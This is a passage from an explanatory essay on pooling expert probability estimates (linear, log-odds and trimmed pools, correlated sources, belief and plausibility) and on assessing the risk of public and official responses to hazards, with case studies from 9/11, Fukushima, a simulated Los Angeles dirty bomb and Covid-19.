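Here p₁ to pₙ are the sources' probabilities and w₁ to wₙ their weights. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces the rule to work by Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace. With equal weights, the four solar storm figures give (2.8 + 6 + 5 + 30) / 4, or 11.0%.

The log-odds pool, also known as the logarithmic pool, averages the logarithms of the odds and then converts the result back to a probability:

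ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

The study's odds are 0.028/0.972, and their natural logarithm is −3.55. The log odds for the panel, the report and the poll are −2.75, −2.94 and −0.85. The average of the four is −2.52, which corresponds to odds of 0.080 and a probability of 7.4%.

The two rules give similar answers when no source is extreme. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes a meteorologist whose models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 35% and the log-odds pool 31%. The rules diverge when an estimate is close to zero, as estimates for catastrophes often are. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%. The log-odds pool then gives about 3% and the linear pool about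 25%.

A very low estimate hardly moves a linear pool. If one of four equally weighted sources lowered its estimate from 1% to one in a billion, the pool would fall by only a quarter of a percentage point. A high estimate moves it a lot. In the solar storm case, the poll alone contributes 7.5 of the 11.0 percentage points. In the log-odds pool, lowering an estimate from 1% to 0.1% shifts the pooled log-odds about as much as raising it from 1% to 9%. A single estimate of zero makes the log-odds pool zero, whatever the other estimates are.

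This sensitivity to low probabilities can be an advantage, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates with a monster hiding under one of several beds. Suppose instead that two engineers investigate a blackout. One gives a cyberattack 50%, a hardware fault 49.99% and a solar storm 0.01%. The other gives the storm 50%, the fault 49.99% and the cyberattack 0.01%. Each has nearly ruled out one cause, so the fault is the only one both consider plausible. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each cause and rescales the results to sum to 1. It gives the fault 97%, while the linear pool leaves it at 49.99%.

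The log-odds pool also handles new evidence more consistently than the linear pool. Suppose a satellite reading doubles the odds of a disabling storm. With equal weights, the log-odds pool rises from 7.4% to 13.8%, whether the four sources update before pooling or the assessor updates the pooled figure. The linear pool gives 18.1% if the sources update first and 19.7% if the assessor updates the pooled figure. Partly for reasons like this, Dietrich and List defend linear pooling only as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, and prefer other rules when the aim is to reflect the evidence. *Support for geometric pooling* finds that geometric averaging fits the Bayesian use of evidence better.

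These arguments assume that the people who gave the low numbers meant them. This is safer to assume of an engineer who has inspected the equipment than of someone answering a poll.

### How the poll asked its question

Suppose the assessor gives the study and the panel a weight of 0.4 each, the report 0.2 because it partly restates the other two, and the poll zero. The linear pool then gives 4.5% and the log-odds pool 4.3%, so the choice of rule makes little difference once the poll is excluded.

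Giving the public no weight may seem harsh. If the poll instead gets a weight of 0.1 and the other weights shrink in proportion, to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.18, the linear pool rises to 7.1% and the log-odds pool to 5.3%.

Suppose the pollster had asked for the answer as "1 in X" and the median had been 1 in 15 million, as it was when graduates estimated the chance of human extinction in that format. With the same weights, the linear pool gives 4.1%, more than three times the log-odds pool's 1.2%. Under the log-odds rule, adding the original poll raised the estimate by one percentage point, while changing the format of its question lowered the estimate by about four. The Question format and the pooling rule therefore both matter more here than whether public opinion gets a weight of 0 or 0.1.

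If the poll's median had been zero, the assessor would have had to replace it with a small positive number to keep the log-odds pool above zero. Using one in a million would give a pooled estimate of 1.5%, and using one in a billion would give 0.8%, so this arbitrary choice could nearly halve the estimate.

Dropping the highest and lowest figures before averaging gives some protection. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes such "trimmed" pools. Trimming the original four figures leaves the panel and the report, which average 5.5%. With the poll at 1 in 15 million, trimming leaves the study and the report, which average 3.9%. The result is steadier than the log-odds pool, but trimming discards the study in the first case and the panel in the second only because their figures were at the extremes. It would be better to leave out the poll in both cases because its answer depends so heavily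 on the format.

The same difficulty arises in calculating the weights. Organisers can weight panel members by their scores on test questions, as Cooke and colleagues do, but a published study and a poll have no comparable scores. The weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore remain the assessor's judgement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The study, the report and the panel all fall between 2.8% and 6%, which looks like reassuring agreement. How reassuring it is depends on whether they could have made the same mistake. Suppose n equally reliable sources have errors of variance σ², and the correlation between any two sources' errors is r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, the sources always err together. The variance of the average error is

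σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of independent sources would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The correlated sources therefore carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5 independent sources. Adding more equally correlated sources helps very little, since ten would be worth about 1.8 and no number could be worth more than 2.

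Even physicists can underestimate errors that their measurements share. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* shows a history of the recommended values for the speed of light. For more than two decades, the stated uncertainty ranges excluded the value physicists now accept, although the people who set them had presumably tried to allow for systematic error.

Independence also affects what the combined estimate should be. An average always lies between the lowest and highest answers. This is sensible if the sources reflect different interpretations of the same evidence, but sources based on different evidence may together justify a higher figure than any of them gives alone. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in that case and averaging when the information is shared.

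Suppose the study, the report and the panel's estimate were all based on a prior probability of 2% for the storm. The study's 2.8% then implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, the report's 5% a ratio of 2.6 and the panel's 6% a ratio of 3.1. If their evidence is independent, the ratios multiply to about 11.4 and the probability rises to 18.9%. If all three relied on exactly the same evidence, a plain average of their log odds gives 4.4%.

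| Correlation between the three sources | Equivalent independent sources | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 4.4% |

To get the last column, the assessor averages the logarithms of the three ratios, multiplies the average by the number of equivalent independent sources and adds the result to the starting log odds. This method is exact only when the sources are equally reliable and the evidence follows a normal distribution, but it shows how much an assumption about independence can change the answer. The answer also depends on the starting probability. If all three sources had started from 4% instead of 2%, independent evidence would give only 5.3%.

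Some forecasters correct an average by "extremizing" it, which means moving it further from the starting probability. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts never makes the best use of what the forecasters know. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) uses a model in which the average needs extremizing more often than not when forecasters hold different amounts of information.

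The correction is risky for rare events because many formulas move the average away from 50%, and so closer to zero. An online post, *Aggregating forecasts*, describes one that multiplies the average log odds by a factor, with best-fitting values between 1.16 and 3.92. Applied to the 4.3% estimate, those factors give anything from 2.6% down to about 1 in 200,000. But if the sources started from 2%, their evidence pointed upwards, and the correction should raise the estimate. An assessor who doesn't know what the sources believed at the start shouldn't extremize their average.

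### When the report repeats the other sources

Suppose the assessor follows the report's citations and finds that its 5% comes entirely from the study and the panel. Averaging the study's 2.8% and the panel's 6% gives 5% only if the panel gets about 69% of the weight and the study 31%. The report's weight of 0.2 therefore adds about 0.14 to the panel's weight and 0.06 to the study's.

The assessor should drop the report and give the study and the panel a weight of 0.5 each. The linear pool then gives 4.4% and the log-odds pool 4.1%, almost the same as before, because averaging limits the effect of double counting. Multiplying does not limit it. If the study and the panel had independent evidence and both started from 2%, together they would justify an estimate of 8.3%, and counting the report as a third independent source would wrongly raise that to 18.9%.

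If the report gives a good reason to trust the panel more than the study, the assessor can give the panel more weight, which is easier to defend than counting the panel twice. The panel probably read the study too, so even these two sources may not be independent.

### When to keep the answers apart

Morgan generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgements instead of combining them. If the experts hold very different models of how something works, the combined figure may represent nobody's view. The panel's 6%, for example, could be the average of one camp's 2% and another's 10%. The first camp might think that safety switches would disconnect most of the grid before a storm damaged it, and the second that the storm would burn out transformers too quickly for the switches to help. A government that sees both figures can pay for tests of the switches, which might settle the question,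 but one that sees only the average would not know that such a test exists.

Morgan also warns against feeding experts' combined distributions into a non-linear model, meaning one that does more than add up its inputs. Even multiplying two probabilities can give a misleading result. Suppose an astronomer gives a 10% chance of a storm strong enough to threaten the grid and a 60% chance that the grid fails if the storm comes, while a grid engineer gives 30% and 20%. Both put the chance of a blackout at 6%, but averaging their inputs first gives a 20% chance of the storm and a 40% chance of failure, which multiply to 8%.

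The agreement on 6% may also be an accident. If the astronomer is right about storms and the engineer is right about grids, the chance is 10% × 20%, or 2%. No weighted average of their final answers could produce 2%, because both answers are 6%. The assessor should calculate the result separately for each expert, then find out which inputs come from that expert's own field.

In other cases, the sources have too little basis for any probability. Morgan's warning about missing expertise applies especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. Kutej and Rass use "ignorance" for a worse situation, in which nobody can give a meaningful distribution or even a plausible range. Questionnaires don't always let experts say that they don't know. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which covers two flame retardants, the experts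 complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know". If experts who don't know still have to answer, readers can't tell from the average that those answers were uninformed.

A large gap between the results of the two pooling rules is a warning that the combined estimate depends heavily on the choice of formula. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics and the concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and 25% respectively. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 12.6% and the log-odds pool 1.8%. A planner given only one of these figures would not see how much it reflects the formula rather than the risk.

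### Belief, plausibility and ranges

The 0.1% and 25% figures appear in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The brief argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance accounts for most of the uncertainty about catastrophes with no record. It recommends a method that separates the two.

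Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides definitely have no star, so up to four could have one, and he calls this upper limit of 4/6 Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility, here 3/6, is the share of ignorance. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a star a probability of 1/3.

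An expert can describe a catastrophe in the same way, with three shares that add up to 1. C is the support for it happening, N is the support for it not happening, and I is the ignorance. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N). The panel's 6% for the solar storm could come from C = 0.06, N = 0.94 and I = 0, which gives a Plausibility of 6%. It could also come from C = 0.03, N = 0.47 and I = 0.5, which gives a Plausibility of 53%. The panel would write 6% on a questionnaire in both cases, but it would have much more to learn in the second.

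Combining experts' judgements is harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's answer reflects ignorance rather than evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%.

If the two experts instead assign all their remaining belief to no catastrophe, their views partly conflict. Multiplying their beliefs gives 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, for agreement on a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling instead for experts who have read the same evidence.

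The two original percentages can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose. This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, but it also shows that the method needs at least as many judgements as pooling does. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, while each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

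Lohn's formula for the probability, C / (C + N), has a similar weakness. If an expert has a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, N is zero and the formula gives 100%, so an analyst shouldn't convert the shares back to a probability when nearly all of the total is ignorance.

A simpler option is to report an interval. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, describe models in which one person's 20% and another's 40% become a collective opinion of 20% to 40%. For the solar storm, the study, the panel and the report give 2.8% to 6%. This method requires no weights beyond the choice of which sources to include, and including the poll would raise the top of the interval to 30%. However, adding a source can never narrow the interval, even if the source is excellent and agrees with the others.

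Planners can also do without a probability. Kutej and Rass mention robust decision making, which looks for measures that work acceptably across many possible futures. A stock of spare transformers might be worth having in most of them. But if the money could go to either transformers or vaccines, planners need some idea of how likely those futures are to choose between them.

### Why a number is still useful

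Refusing to give a number usually means using words, which can confuse experts as well as poll respondents. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to terms proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000 from member to member, and some members' range for "likely" overlapped with other members' range for "not likely".

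A decision also implies a probability, even if nobody states it. Suppose that protecting the grid costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a blackout that would cost $100 billion. Counting only money, the protection is worth buying if the chance of the blackout is above 2%. A minister who turns it down on these figures is acting as if the chance were lower, and stating that estimate would let other people challenge it.

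Lohn also recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but he would have them ask two more questions: how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This takes little extra effort, and the answers would show whether a panel's 6% reflects good evidence that a blackout is unlikely or hardly any evidence at all. He admits that experts may be no more accurate about the strength of evidence than about probabilities, and they have had less practice at judging it.

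### Reporting weights and ranges

An assessor should publish the original figures beside the combined estimate, with the exact question each source answered. The assessor should also date the weights, give reasons for them and warn that they are judgements. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence for almost all the choices organisers make when eliciting expert opinion, and there is even less for how to weight a mixture of studies, panels and polls.

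A sensitivity table shows how the estimate moves when the assessor changes one choice at a time. For the solar storm, it could look like this:

| Version | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate: study 0.4, panel 0.4, report 0.2, poll 0 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Equal weights for all four | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Poll gets 0.1 and answers 30% | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| Poll gets 0.1 and answers 1 in 15 million | 4.1% | 1.2% |
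| Without the report | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Without the panel | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Without the study | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Study has a 70% chance of being sound, not 90% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The assessor could report "about 4% to 5%, or between 3% and 6% if we leave out any one of the three main sources". Another decimal place would suggest more precision than the weights can support. The 3% to 6% range shows only how much the estimate depends on the assessor's choices, so it isn't a confidence interval. All three sources could still be wrong in the same direction. If a panel is split between 2% and 10%, that split needs to be reported separately.

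Of the 16 estimates in the table, 15 are above the 2% at which protecting the grid becomes worth its cost. The exception requires a log-odds pool, some weight for the poll and a question in the "1 in X" format. An official who wants to challenge the decision would therefore do better to question the cost of the protection, or whether it halves the risk, than to argue whether the panel should get a weight of 0.4 or 0.5.

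## Assessing the risk of the response

In the solar storm example, protecting the grid is worth its cost only if the protection halves the chance of a blackout. It might not, because operators could install it badly or fit it to the wrong transformers. Paying for it could also leave less money for flood defences. None of these dangers affects how often storms occur, so an estimate of the storm risk leaves them out.

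*The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance document for IPCC authors, defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences, whether from climate change or from human responses to it. Response risk is the possibility that a measure fails to achieve its aim or harms something else that people value. Earlier assessments concentrated on the effects of climate change itself, and the IPCC describes the role of responses as a new emphasis in its Sixth Assessment.

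The guidance uses "risk" only for harm that might not happen. More air conditioning will certainly increase demand for electricity, so Reisinger and colleagues call that a trade-off. An assessor has to include both risks and trade-offs, since a harm that is certain matters at least as much as a possible harm of the same size.

The word has a broader meaning in the work of Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, who collected cases in which measures to protect health or the environment created new risks. They call the danger that a measure is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger it creates a countervailing risk. They also distinguish four kinds of trade-off, depending on whether the new harm is of the same kind and whether it falls on the same people:

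| | Same people | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Offset: a traveller avoids flying and dies in a car crash | Transfer: a flood wall protects one town and sends the water to the next |
| **Different kind of harm** | Substitution: a patient escapes radiation but dies from lack of care on the journey | Transformation: closing schools protects old people from infection and costs children part of their education |

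An assessor can work out an offset by subtracting one number of deaths from another. The other three also require a judgement about whose losses, or which kinds of loss, matter more.

### Why public opinion is direct evidence here

Both the authorities and the public respond to a hazard. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered about 3,400 people, but roughly 144,000 left. An assessor who counted only the people covered by the advice would have missed more than 97% of the evacuation.

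Dread makes polls poor evidence of how likely a hazard is, but it also helps determine what people do, so a poll that measures dread is direct evidence about the response. In July 2020, a survey by the consultancy Kekst CNC found that the average British respondent thought Covid-19 had killed about 7% of the population, roughly a hundred times the true figure. That answer is useless as a death count, and some respondents were probably bad with small percentages. But someone who really believes that one person in 14 has died will behave differently from someone who knows the true figure.

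Fear can make people avoid a product whether or not it is dangerous. In the year of the Chernobyl accident, the price of Swedish reindeer meat fell by 54%, even though the government inspected the meat and removed any that was contaminated.

Trust affects whether people follow instructions. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) describes how the US Army said its programme to destroy chemical weapons couldn't release any into the environment. The programme then released mustard gas and sarin, and each time the Army told people there had been no danger. Many people stopped believing the Army's promises, and they might not believe a real warning either. Blame also affects how people respond, because those who hold a company or an industry responsible for a disaster may boycott it or demand a ban.

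### Road deaths after September 2001

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed 256 people aboard four aircraft and many more on the ground. Air travel in the United States then fell, and in October it was 20% lower than a year earlier. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, asked whether some of the people who stopped flying had died on the roads instead.

No record exists of who drove after the September 11 attacks because they were afraid to fly, so Gigerenzer looked for signs of a shift to driving in traffic statistics. Travel on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance driving, had been growing by about 1% a year, but in the last three months of 2001 it was 5.2% higher than a year before. Fatal crashes also exceeded their 1996–2000 average in each of the 12 months after the attacks. Gigerenzer subtracted nine crashes a month, because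 2001 had already been slightly above that average, which left 1,505 extra crashes. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 deaths, about six times the number of people killed on the four aircraft.

Other researchers have reached very different totals for the same events. *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and attributed 327 deaths a month in late 2001 to the attacks, while Gigerenzer's method gives about 336 for October to December combined. Blalock and colleagues put the eventual total at up to 2,300.

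*Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths in those three months. It did find an increase in deaths in the Northeast, along with more fatal accidents in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs, and suggested that stress made people near the attacks drive worse. But the test for extra driving used only nine monthly figures and had about a 23% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one in the data. The chance of a negative result was therefore 77% if such a rise was real, compared with 95% if there was no rise. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77/0.95, or about 0.8, so the negative result is only weak evidence against the extra driving.

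*Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* makes a more basic criticism, arguing that Gigerenzer's design couldn't test his hypothesis. National totals show that flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but they can't show that the people who gave up flying were the ones who died. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals is known as the ecological fallacy. New security checks had also made flying slower, so some people may have driven to avoid the queues. Their deaths would then have resulted from the authorities' actions, and calming the public wouldn't have prevented them.

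The evidence therefore supports an estimate of several hundred to a couple of thousand extra deaths, many of them probably caused by fear. This estimate is precise enough to justify including such deaths in an assessment of the next attack, but not to predict their number.

The same fear can have different effects in another country. In March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism. To predict the harm from avoidance, an assessor needs to know what people will do instead, which a poll about fear alone won't show.

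### The Fukushima evacuation

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and more than 150,000 people left the surrounding area, most under government orders. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised about 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", which local panels attribute to the aftermath, including exhausting journeys, interrupted medical care and life in shelters. Most of the dead were old. More than 50 hospital and care-home patients died during the evacuation or soon after.

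Estimates of deaths from radiation are much lower. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) modelled the spread of the fallout and estimated about 130 eventual cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The United Nations committee on radiation effects has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute to radiation, and doesn't expect future cancers from it to be detectable in the statistics.

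To judge whether the evacuation was a mistake, we should compare the 2,300 deaths it caused with the deaths it prevented, not with the 130 deaths from radiation. Radiation killed few people partly because so many left. Ten Hoeve and Jacobson estimate that the evacuation prevented at most 245 deaths.

The first figure is also uncertain. The panels counted people whom the earthquake or tsunami would have driven from their homes anyway. Neighbouring Miyagi Prefecture gives some idea of how many. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed several times as many people there as in Fukushima, yet Miyagi has recognised only about 930 related deaths. Even if 930 of Fukushima's related deaths would have happened without the nuclear accident, roughly 1,400 remain, more than five times the highest estimate of lives saved.

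The officials who ordered the evacuation in March 2011 didn't know how much radiation the reactors would release, and a much larger release was possible. An assessor should judge their decision by the range of outcomes that seemed possible at the time, and then use the actual deaths to improve the estimate for the next evacuation.

How officials and staff carried out the evacuation also mattered. Nomura and colleagues (2013) studied five nursing homes in one city near the plant and found that residents' death rate after the accident was 2.7 times the earlier rate. The homes' results ranged from a rate nearly three times as high to no clear increase. Careful preparation could explain some of that difference. If so, instead of evacuating everyone at once or nobody, officials could have moved healthy residents quickly while frail patients sheltered indoors until staff, vehicles and a destination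 were ready.

The response continued for years after the evacuation. Japan shut down its other reactors, amid strong public opposition to nuclear power, and replaced much of their output with imported fuel. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the cold killed more people than the accident had. Their estimate is less direct than a count of patients who died on evacuation buses, because it depends on a statistical link between prices and winter deaths. Still, an assessment that covered only the evacuation would omit this harm.

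### A simulated attack on Los Angeles

*Assessment of the Regional Economic Impacts of Catastrophic Events* (Giesecke, Burns and colleagues, 2012) estimates the cost of public avoidance after a hypothetical terrorist attack with a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive mixed with radioactive material, in the financial district of Los Angeles. The bomb kills 180 people and does little damage to buildings, but the authorities close the district for 30 days to clean it up.

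The team showed 625 people across the country a mock newspaper article and newscasts about the attack, then asked how they would behave. According to CREATE, the University of Southern California centre that took part in the study, 41% said they still wouldn't consider shopping or eating in the district six months after the attack. On average, people wanted 25% more pay to work there. The researchers put these answers into a model of the regional economy. In the model, deaths, injuries and closed businesses cost just over $1 billion, while the total over ten years came to nearly $16 billion, so avoidance cost about 15 times as much as the immediate damage.

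The type of event affected people's reactions more than the number of deaths did. Burns reports in *RDD Attack on Los Angeles* that the survey also described an earthquake that killed 195 people and, like the bomb, left the area unsafe for 30 days. The earthquake killed slightly more people than the bomb, but respondents were much more willing to return after it.

The ratio of 15 to one depends heavily on the model's inputs. In a working paper with the same title, Giesecke, Burns and colleagues (2010) took their behavioural assumptions from earlier research instead of a survey, and got a ratio of about eight to one. Avoidance cost $3.0 billion in a typical later year, and $2.9 billion of that came from a single assumption, that investors would want returns about a fifth higher before putting money into the district. The team inferred this from an assumed 15% fall in property prices, which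 was roughly the midpoint of the falls of zero to 36% found in studies of disease outbreaks and hazardous waste sites.

The two versions also show how much stated intentions can differ from figures based on behaviour. The working paper assumed that workers would want 0.25% more pay, half the lowest premium in a study of what American employers pay for dangerous work. Survey respondents asked for 25%, which is 100 times as much. Ordinary workplace dangers may be a poor guide to radiation, but survey respondents can name any wage without risking a job. The true figure is probably between the two.

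Both versions measure losses to Los Angeles. James Giesecke points out that regions compete for customers, businesses and workers, so some of the lost trade would move elsewhere. The national loss would therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The model is still useful for comparing official measures. The working paper estimates that keeping the district closed for a second month would cost another $1.9 billion. If fear of leftover contamination caused half of the avoidance, a longer clean-up would have to reduce that half by at least 31% to pay for itself.

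### Too little response, and the fear of panic

Underreaction can also kill, though all three cases make overreaction look like the main danger. In 1977 a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky killed 165 people. Most of the customers in the crowded main room began filing calmly towards two side exits. Clarke argues that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have got out if they had felt urgency sooner.

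Officials may create the same problem by withholding or softening a warning because they expect panic. At Three Mile Island, representatives of the plant's owner didn't tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was, because they wanted to limit "panic and concern". In early March 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York urged residents to go about their lives as usual, and later said he had been trying to avoid panic.

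The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people. In a note added just afterwards, *Fear of Fear* (2003) claims that officials and experts who knew a wave might be coming decided not to warn people because they feared panic. But the region had no tsunami warning system at the time, so fear of panic can't fully explain the lack of warning. *Fear of Fear* also uses the term "panic panic" for the alarm officials feel when they wrongly believe the public is about to panic.

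False reassurance can be worse than silence. In 2009 small earthquakes had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months when a senior official told residents there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors argued that the reassurance led some of the victims to stay indoors that night instead of going outside after the first tremors, as they normally would have. An appeal court upheld the official's manslaughter conviction but shortened his sentence, and acquitted six scientists and engineers who had been convicted with him.

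Research on disasters gives officials little reason to expect panic. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that he could think of only a few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies. If mass panic broke out in one disaster in 20, and each study covered a different disaster, there should have been about 35 cases. Survivors often say that people "panicked", but they usually go on to describe people who were afraid while they queued, helped strangers or walked away from danger. At the World Trade Center, nearly everyone below the floors that the aircraft hit survived, largely because they left in an orderly way.

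This is strong evidence about floods, earthquakes and fires, but Clarke acknowledges that nobody has done a full statistical survey. Quarantelli was giving his impression of a large body of work, and researchers usually arrive after the event. Uncontrolled flight sometimes happens, as in the Tokyo firestorm of 1945. Most of the disasters studied were also local, visible and brief, whereas a severe pandemic would be none of these.

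The public's response to a risk can be dangerous even when nobody panics. A traveller may calmly decide to drive 800 miles instead of flying, and an investor may calmly sell an office in Los Angeles. Officials who look only for panic will miss orderly reactions that seem reasonable to the people involved but are very harmful in total.

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites, the people in charge, can fear panic, cause it or panic themselves, an idea often called elite panic. One of their examples is the American anthrax attacks of 2001. The second possibility fits a disaster at a football stadium in Ghana in 2001, where police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 when the exits were locked, and about 130 people died. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and selected examples can't show how often elites respond in these ways.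 An assessor should still include the behaviour of officials among the things that could go wrong.

### Fear and policy in Covid-19

People argued about both errors during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 28 February 2020 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had written the preface to *Risk vs. Risk*, published a column suggesting that many Americans were more frightened of the virus than they had reason to be. A month later he argued that the numbers justified very strict precautions. His first column applied a sound general finding, that people neglect probability when an outcome is frightening, to a hazard whose probability was still rising fast. Evidence that people often overreact is not enough to show that they are overreacting to a particular hazard.

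British officials worried instead that people would soon tire of restrictions. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter in March 2020 asking for the evidence behind "behavioural fatigue". It is hard to say how much this worry delayed the first lockdown, since ministers had other reasons to hesitate. In 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate depends on how much people would have cut their contacts without an order, but it shows why a wrong guess about public behaviour can matter as much as a wrong guess about the virus.

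The day before that lockdown, the government's behavioural advisers wrote that many people still didn't feel personally threatened. They listed several options, including "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to increase the sense of threat among complacent people. The writer Laura Dodsworth and others later accused the government of using fear to manipulate people and of doing lasting harm. Defenders point out that the same document said such messages also had to tell people how to protect themselves, and that the advisers didn't choose the campaign. Both sides assume that official messages strongly affected how afraid people were, but with thousands dying and the news covering little else, many would have been frightened anyway.

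The best evidence on what people did without being ordered to comes from the United States. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) used mobile phone data to track visits to 2.25 million businesses. They compared similar businesses in the same area, on either side of a boundary between a local government that had ordered people to stay at home and one that hadn't. Visits fell by about 60%, but the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall, so most of it was due to people's own choices. The comparison may understate the effect of the orders, since an order in one county can also alarm people in the next. Even so, an assessor who attributed the whole loss to lockdowns would have greatly overestimated how much trade would recover when they ended.

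Avoidance can reduce one risk while increasing another. Staying away from crowded shops slowed the spread of Covid-19, but people also stayed away from hospitals. By the end of March 2020, weekly admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies in England were about 40% below their 2019 level, according to Mafham and colleagues (2020). Some of the people who stayed away presumably died or suffered lasting damage at home. Both fear and the official request to protect the health service may have kept them away, and we can't tell from admission figures how much each contributed.

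### How risk registers score public reaction

Several governments include public reaction when they score a hazard. The UK's National Risk Register lists "behavioural impacts" as one of seven kinds of impact, covering changes in what people do and levels of public outrage. Norway's national risk analysis has a similar category for social and psychological reactions. Its assessors consider whether an event would be unfamiliar or deliberate, whether it would hit vulnerable groups, whether people could escape it, and whether they would feel that the authorities had failed them.

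The United States has used a formula. Its *Strategic National Risk Assessment* of 2011 estimated the number of people who would suffer significant distress as

distress = familiarity factor × (5 × deaths + injuries + ½ × people displaced)

where the familiarity factor ranges from 1.0 for familiar events to 1.3 for unfamiliar ones that people dread. Counting only deaths, the Los Angeles bomb would score 1.3 × 5 × 180, or 1,170, and the earthquake 1.0 × 5 × 195, or 975. The bomb therefore scores 20% higher.

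This probably understates the difference in behaviour. Giesecke and colleagues describe an experiment by Burns and Slovic with invented accidents and attacks, in which the number of deaths had little effect on how risky people thought the event was. Whether it involved terrorism or an infectious disease mattered much more. The American formula instead makes deaths the main term and the type of event a small adjustment. It measures distress rather than lost trade, so it may be adequate for planning mental health services but would be a poor way to predict who will go back to work.

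In all three countries, officials or experts estimate how the public would react, and they could often check their estimates by asking people. A combined impact score also doesn't show why a hazard is rated highly. If the main reason is that people would avoid the area for years, an honest account of the clean-up may help more than another wall or vaccine, but readers can't tell that from the matrix.

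### Adding the response to an assessment

An assessor can estimate response risk in four steps. The first is to list the responses that authorities might order and those that the public might make unprompted, including doing nothing. The second is to estimate how many people would respond in each way. The third is to estimate the harm each response would cause and the harm it would prevent. The last is to put the results on separate lines next to the hazard estimate. A published hazard estimate may already include the effects of some response, so the assessor needs to check that no harm is counted twice.

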